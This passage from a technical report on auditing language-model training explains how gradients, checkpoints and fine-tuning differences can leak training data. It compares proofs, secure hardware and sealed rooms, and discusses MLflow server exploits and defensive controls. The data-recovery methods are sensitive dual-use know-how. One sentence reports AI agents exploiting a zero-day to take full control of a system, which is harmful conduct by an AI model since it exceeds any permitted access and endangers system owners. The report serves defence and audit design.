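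Here Δ is the example's own step, θ_c and θ_c′ are the checkpoints before and after it, and θ* is the final weights. Suppose the toy model's training ends at w = 1.5. The first example's step is 0.18, which gives 2 × 0.18 × 0.5 − 0.18 × 0.14 = 0.155. The second's is −0.04, which gives −0.034, so that example pushed the model away from its final weights. In a real run the estimate is rougher, because the weights change between the checkpoint and the step.

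### Gradients inside checkpoints

Replay requires more than the weights. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, and a checkpoint without them cannot reproduce the next step. Ge and colleagues write the first average, called the first moment, as

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

where gₜ is the batch gradient at step t and β₁ is a constant, typically 0.9. Anyone who has the first moments from two consecutive steps can solve for the gradient:

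gₜ = (mₜ − β₁mₜ₋₁) / (1 − β₁)

If an optimizer's first moment has a decay rate of 0.9 and falls from 2 to 0.4 in one step, the gradient is (0.4 − 1.8) / 0.1 = −14. A developer who deletes all gradients but saves a full checkpoint at every step can therefore still recover every batch gradient. In a differentially private run, the formula gives only the noisy sum, which the privacy guarantee covers.

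With checkpoints k steps apart, the same subtraction gives a weighted sum:

mₜ − β₁ᵏmₜ₋ₖ = (1 − β₁)(gₜ + β₁gₜ₋₁ + … + β₁ᵏ⁻¹gₜ₋ₖ₊₁)

At ReplayAudit's spacing of five steps, the newest of the five summed gradients has 24% of the total weight and the oldest has 16%. The sum covers 160 texts, slightly more than the 128 reviews from which SOMP recovered meaningful text, and each gradient was computed with a different set of model weights. An attacker would probably recover much less from the sum than from a single gradient, but nobody appears to have tested this.

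Even one checkpoint contains a mixture of recent gradients, because the first moment is a weighted sum of past gradients. The last batch has 10% of the weight, and the last 44 batches together have 99%. A checkpoint saved just after the model trained on a sensitive file therefore reveals more about that file than one saved a few hundred steps later.

Storing the weights alone is safer. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) explains that an attacker who sees only Adam's weight changes cannot work out the gradient of a single step, because each change also depends on earlier steps. The first step is an exception. Adam's running averages start at zero, so the first change reveals the sign of every entry in the gradient, which can be enough to recover training text. *MineGrad* (2026) attacks LoRA fine-tuning in a federated setting, and from one such Adam step it recovered every token in 16-token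 texts and 78% of the tokens in 32-token texts.

Checkpoints also take up a lot of space. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), a full checkpoint is at least seven times as large as the model in its two-byte format. It therefore takes up at least as much space as seven batch gradients, so storing checkpoints instead of every batch gradient saves space only if the checkpoints are more than seven steps apart. ReplayAudit avoids this problem because LoRA trains so few weights that a checkpoint for the 7-billion-weight model is only 61 MB.

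Some systems designed for frequent checkpointing store or copy gradients instead of saving a full checkpoint each time. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (2025) stores gradients because a gradient is a third the size of the change between two full checkpoints. *Checkmate* (2025) copies gradients from the network at every step and sends them to separate machines, which use them to keep an up-to-date copy of the model. An auditor or security officer should therefore check whether a "checkpoint" archive contains gradients.

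### What two sets of weights reveal

An attacker with two checkpoints but no optimizer state can still study the difference between them, which under plain gradient descent is the sum of the gradients in between. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that an ordinary inversion attack treats this sum as if all the gradients came from the first checkpoint, and that the mismatch grows with the number of steps. *NL-SME* (2025) instead uses points on the straight line between the two checkpoints, but the real path may have curved away from it. Still, SOMP's results show that a wide gap between checkpoints does not rule out reconstruction when the dataset is tiny.

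For larger datasets, attackers have mostly recovered general properties of the data. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mix of subjects in the fine-tuning data from the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. It uses made-up checkpoints for the steps in between, but an audit archive would supply the real ones.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched public text for passages whose gradients add up to the observed change in a model's weights. They fine-tuned a model to sort news articles by topic, then used their method to select and label 1,000 Wikipedia passages. A second model trained on those passages sorted the articles with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for training on random passages and 88% for training on the real data. The method can select useful passages without finding the training texts. In a test on web documents,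 the selected passages improved the model a good deal but were hardly closer to the real documents than random passages were, by the paper's measures of similarity.

Specific facts can come back if the fine-tuning data repeat them often. Researchers have known since at least 2019, when Zanella-Béguelin, Rühle and colleagues, in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, compared versions of a model before and after an update, that the difference can reveal details of the new data. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, turned such a comparison into a way of generating text. They start both models on an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", and score each possible next token by

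(1 + β) log p_new − β log p_old

where p_new and p_old are its probabilities in the fine-tuned and the original model. Suppose β is 1 and fine-tuning has raised the probability of a drug's name from 0.1% to 10%, while a common word has stayed at 20%. The method then makes the drug's name 50 times as likely as the common word, although the fine-tuned model alone would prefer the common word.

The researchers tested models that others had fine-tuned on synthetic documents about five invented subjects, such as a drug approval. In 16 of 20 cases, the generated text reproduced at least two of the invented facts exactly. It also mentioned Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert whom the language model that wrote the documents had put into many of them. The method needs only the two models' output probabilities, not their weights or optimizer state. An auditor could use it to learn what a stretch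 of training taught the model, and a thief could use it to look for a hazardous method that many documents describe. A fact from a single document would be much harder to find.

A series of checkpoints also helps with membership inference. An attacker can use the fading advantage that Choi and colleagues use to verify a transcript to estimate roughly when the model trained on a text, although the signal is clearer for groups of texts than for one. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) compared an image's score on the finished model with the scores of similar images on an early checkpoint, saved before the model had memorised much. This consistently improved their attack on image classifiers. They deliberately mislabelled the test images to increase memorisation, so ordinary images would leak less.

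The choice of optimizer may also affect how much data leaks. Habani and Refael (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, tried to reconstruct training images from finished weights and found this harder for models trained with Adam than for those trained with plain gradient descent or Muon, a newer optimizer. They studied only the weights, so an archive that also contains Adam's running averages may lose this advantage.

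### Proofs, secure hardware and sealed rooms

An auditor can verify training without reading the batches and checkpoints in three main ways.

| Method | Reported cost | Maturity | What the auditor still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | 122 to 249 seconds per LoRA step | Small models and LoRA | The proof, the hashes and the stated rules |
| Secure hardware | 4% to 15% more training time with random rechecks | Research prototypes | The hardware's signed verdict |
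| Sealed replay room | The replayed steps, plus the slowdown from exact arithmetic | Exact replay tested up to 14 billion weights; the room is a proposal | Whatever results leave the room |

Zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing about the data they check, offer the strongest confidentiality but require the most computation. The figure in the table is for VeriLoRA, which Xia and colleagues cite. An ordinary training step on their own 7-billion-weight model took about 3.5 seconds, though the models used in the two systems may not be comparable. Deng and colleagues cite about 15 minutes and hundreds of gigabytes of memory for a complete training step on an image classifier with 10 million weights. Faster systems exist, but the figures cited here are far from practical for a large model. Xia and colleagues would like to use such proofs instead of opening batches, but note that a proof would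 have to cover the whole replayed stretch, including the optimizer and the link to the sealed records.

Secure hardware is much faster. The 4% to 15% figure comes from the enclave that Ge and colleagues built for differentially private training. The auditor has to trust the chip's maker and its physical protection, and Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat that protection. Shavit proposes inspecting a random sample of chips for signs of tampering. If a developer had 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to make about 3,000 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a training run the size of PaLM, Google's 2022 language model.

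A sealed replay room, such as Shavit's trusted cluster, needs the right chips, and both sides must trust them. As with ZkAudit, the developer must also restrict which programs the auditor may run.

Deng and colleagues avoid replay. Their method, PoLO, divides training into segments. During each segment, it embeds in the weights a watermark derived from a hash of the previous segment's weights. A verifier can read the watermarks without any training data, using 1.5% to 10% of the resources that earlier methods need. The watermarks are evidence that someone did the training in sequence, but they do not show which data the model learned from, so an auditor cannot use them to answer most questions.

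The methods also differ in what the developer has to keep. A proof or an enclave can certify a step as it happens, and the developer can then delete the batch. Replay requires the developer to keep the training data, the checkpoints and the random seeds. If a hospital withdraws its patient notes after a year and the developer deletes them, the hashes remain, but nobody can replay the steps that used the notes. If the developer keeps everything for a possible audit ten years later, it can be stolen during that time, and the seal doesn't prevent a thief from reading it.

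## Attacks on the servers that hold training records

A developer who keeps training records for ten years has to keep attackers out of the server that whole time. In August 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in MLflow, an open-source program that developers use to track their training runs. MLflow is downloaded more than 60 million times a month, according to Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*.

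### What an MLflow server holds

While a model trains, the training code can send settings and measurements, such as the learning rate and the loss, to an MLflow tracking server, which stores them in a database. Larger files, called artifacts, go into separate storage. MLflow's *Artifact Stores* gives model weights, images and data files as examples. A developer could also keep checkpoints, batch lists or a gradient store there.

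In the setup MLflow describes, the operator gives the server a username and password for the database and credentials for the cloud storage. Team members can then fetch files through the server without storage credentials of their own. MLflow warns that this gives everyone who can use the server access to all the artifacts it can reach.

Those credentials may give access to much more than MLflow's own files. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers who use its managed version of MLflow to give the server a role with full access to the S3 storage service. Unless the customer adds other restrictions, such a role can read, overwrite and delete everything the account keeps in S3. Storing gradients and checkpoints in separate folders would not help, because one stolen credential would give access to both.

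By default, an MLflow server accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so a team that wants to share one has to open it to the network. For production use, MLflow recommends adding a login and encryption through a private network or a proxy server.

### The August 2026 attacks

MLflow can notify another web address when its list of models changes. A test function makes the server contact that address and shows the user the reply. The server checked that the address was not internal, but if the site there redirected the request, the server followed the redirect without checking the new destination. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, let an attacker make the server contact addresses inside the developer's network and read the replies.

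On a rented cloud machine, one of those internal addresses belongs to the metadata service, which gives the machine temporary credentials for its role. An attacker who gets these credentials can often use them from another computer until they expire, without going through MLflow again.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and states that MLflow 3.15.0 fixes it. The record describes the attack as needing no login, but Rapid7's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) clarifies that this applies only to servers without authentication, since the flaw does not bypass MLflow's login. According to Arghire's summary of MLflow's advisory, a default server exposes the vulnerable functions without requiring a login.

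A researcher reported the flaw on 12 June, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-64849*. Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) dates the public disclosure to 2 August. The flaw received its official number on 17 August, and attacks began within hours. On 19 August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (2026) attributes the flaw to another product in one sentence, but CISA's own entry in MITRE's record confirms the listing and its date.

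Federal agencies had until 2 September to act, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026). An agency that met the deadline could still have had its credentials stolen two weeks earlier. Installing the fix does not cancel stolen credentials, so the operator also has to replace them. OpenCVE first listed every version before 3.15.0 as affected, but it records an October correction that excluded versions before 3.3.0.

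Arghire quotes the security firm watchTowr as saying that attackers used the flaw to "exfiltrate cloud credentials and secrets". Arghire does not report that anyone took gradients, activations or checkpoints, or reconstructed training data from them. An attacker with the right storage credentials could have copied such records, but might have wanted something else. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to language models, in which the intruders harvested secrets, collected data from its database and installed software to mine cryptocurrency.

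### Other routes to the same files

MLflow 3.15.0 also fixed a flaw that let a logged-in user read files from another user's artifact folder without permission, according to Action1's *CVE-2026-64849*. This matters for an archive because auditors, contractors and staff may all have accounts on the same server.

Attackers still exploit old flaws. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists attacks from October 2023 to November 2026 on another MLflow flaw, which affects only versions before 2.2.1.

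An attacker may not need a software flaw. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes one way to attack without one, based on tests that IBM runs on companies' defences with their permission.

The tester steals a data scientist's login and opens the scientist's notebook, an interactive file of training code. The tester finds the password for the MLflow tracking server there in plain text and uses it to download models. Hawkins adds that training machines often hold credentials for the tracking server or the company's data stores.

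Attackers have also broken into MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images. *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CISA listed a flaw in the program after AI agents used it to gain full control of a system. The flaw was unknown at the time of the attack, so no update could have prevented it.

### Tools and logs left open

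Some operators leave their machine-learning tools open to anyone on the internet. The security researcher Charan Akiri found thousands of these open tools, including some at large technology companies, according to 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone*. Akiri said the exposed data can include training datasets and sometimes the raw data behind them. Finding thousands shows that the mistake is common, but the count doesn't measure what share of all machine-learning tools are open or how many hold sensitive records.

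Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, studied three model hubs, which are websites where developers publish models and apps that run them. Hugging Face, the largest of the three, hid the button for viewing an app's log from everyone except the app's developer, but any user could still fetch the log of any public app through the site's programming interface.

The researchers collected 972,546 public apps between September 2024 and December 2025. Their software traced secrets, such as database passwords, through each app's code to see whether the app wrote them to its log. It flagged 936 apps. The researchers checked 500 of these by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, which suggests about 176 among all 936. Many false alarms came from apps that logged only the first few characters of a key, or logged it only after an error.

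The software also found 9,372 apps that log what users enter. A language model sorted these by the names and labels of their input fields and classed 5,755 as logging prompts and 62 as logging personal medical data. Training code can also log the data it processes if a developer looking for a bug adds a line that prints each batch. An attacker who finds that log can read the text, however well the developer protects the gradients.

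Hugging Face's training app, AutoTrain, had 32,678 public copies, and its default settings wrote access tokens to the log. If a developer had also switched on remote editing, someone who read the log could take over the app and steal its secrets and models. Of 1,807 public apps with remote editing switched on, only 15 leaked a token.

### From a break-in to recovered data

These cases are evidence of how easily an attacker can reach a server, but not of how much the attacker could then reconstruct. A developer needs to estimate the two separately, because an archive of readable activations on an isolated machine poses a very different risk from a list of average losses on an open server.

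Even the chance of a break-in is hard to estimate from these cases. Security firms often observe attacks on honeypots, which are decoy servers exposed to attack on purpose. Techzine reports that one set of honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions against AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. An operator who opens a server to the internet can therefore expect attacks, but the figure does not apply to an archive on a private network. The attackers also wanted to sell access to AI systems, not to obtain training data.

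### What each control removes

Ordinary security controls work by removing one of the conditions that an attack needs.

| Control | Condition it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private network and login | Strangers can reach the server | Insiders and stolen passwords |
| Narrow permissions for the server | The server's credentials open the archive | Theft from someone who does have access |
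| Separate encryption key | A copied file is readable | The thief also gets the key |
| Deletion date | The record still exists when the thief arrives | Earlier copies and backups |
| Checkpoints stored apart from records | The thief has the matching weights | The model started from public weights |
| Access log | None, but it can reveal a theft | The thief alters the log, or nobody reads it |

The first two controls would have made the MLflow attacks less effective. CrowdSec, a security company, advises operators to keep MLflow off the public internet and to give its account only the storage and database permissions it needs. If the tracking server has no permission to read the gradient store, stealing the server's credentials does not expose the gradients.

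Encryption protects stolen records only if the thief can't use the key. MLflow can have S3 encrypt each file with a key that the developer chooses, but S3 decrypts the file for any role with permission to use that key. If the server's role has this permission, a thief who has the server's credentials can read the files. A developer can avoid this by encrypting the records before uploading them and keeping the key in a different account. If the developer later destroys the key, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including backups and copies stolen without the key.

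Access logs have to come from the storage service as well as from MLflow. Someone with stolen cloud credentials can download files straight from storage, and MLflow's log would not record the download. Since version 3.15.0, MLflow's web interface can also give users a temporary link to a file in S3, which works for anyone who has it and lasts five minutes by default. A storage log can show which files people downloaded from the archive, and whether an auditor downloaded more than the audit required.

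Deletion dates matter because the risk builds up over time. If the chance of a break-in is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Assuming a 2% chance each year that an attacker breaches the server, the chance of a breach while a record is stored is 2% for a record kept for one year and about 18% for one kept for ten. A developer could therefore keep hashes and settings for ten years but delete gradients and activations as soon as the audit that needs them ends.

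The developer must also make sure that deleted files are gone. When a user deletes a training run in MLflow, its files stay in storage until the operator runs a separate clean-up command. MLflow also lets operators set a retention period for traces, its records of an application's inputs and outputs. When the period ends, MLflow moves the traces to other storage, where users can still read them.

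Checkpoints and gradients should be stored under separate accounts with separate credentials, and no single server should be able to read both. When an audit needs both, the developer can copy the few required files into a sealed replay room and delete the copies when the audit ends.
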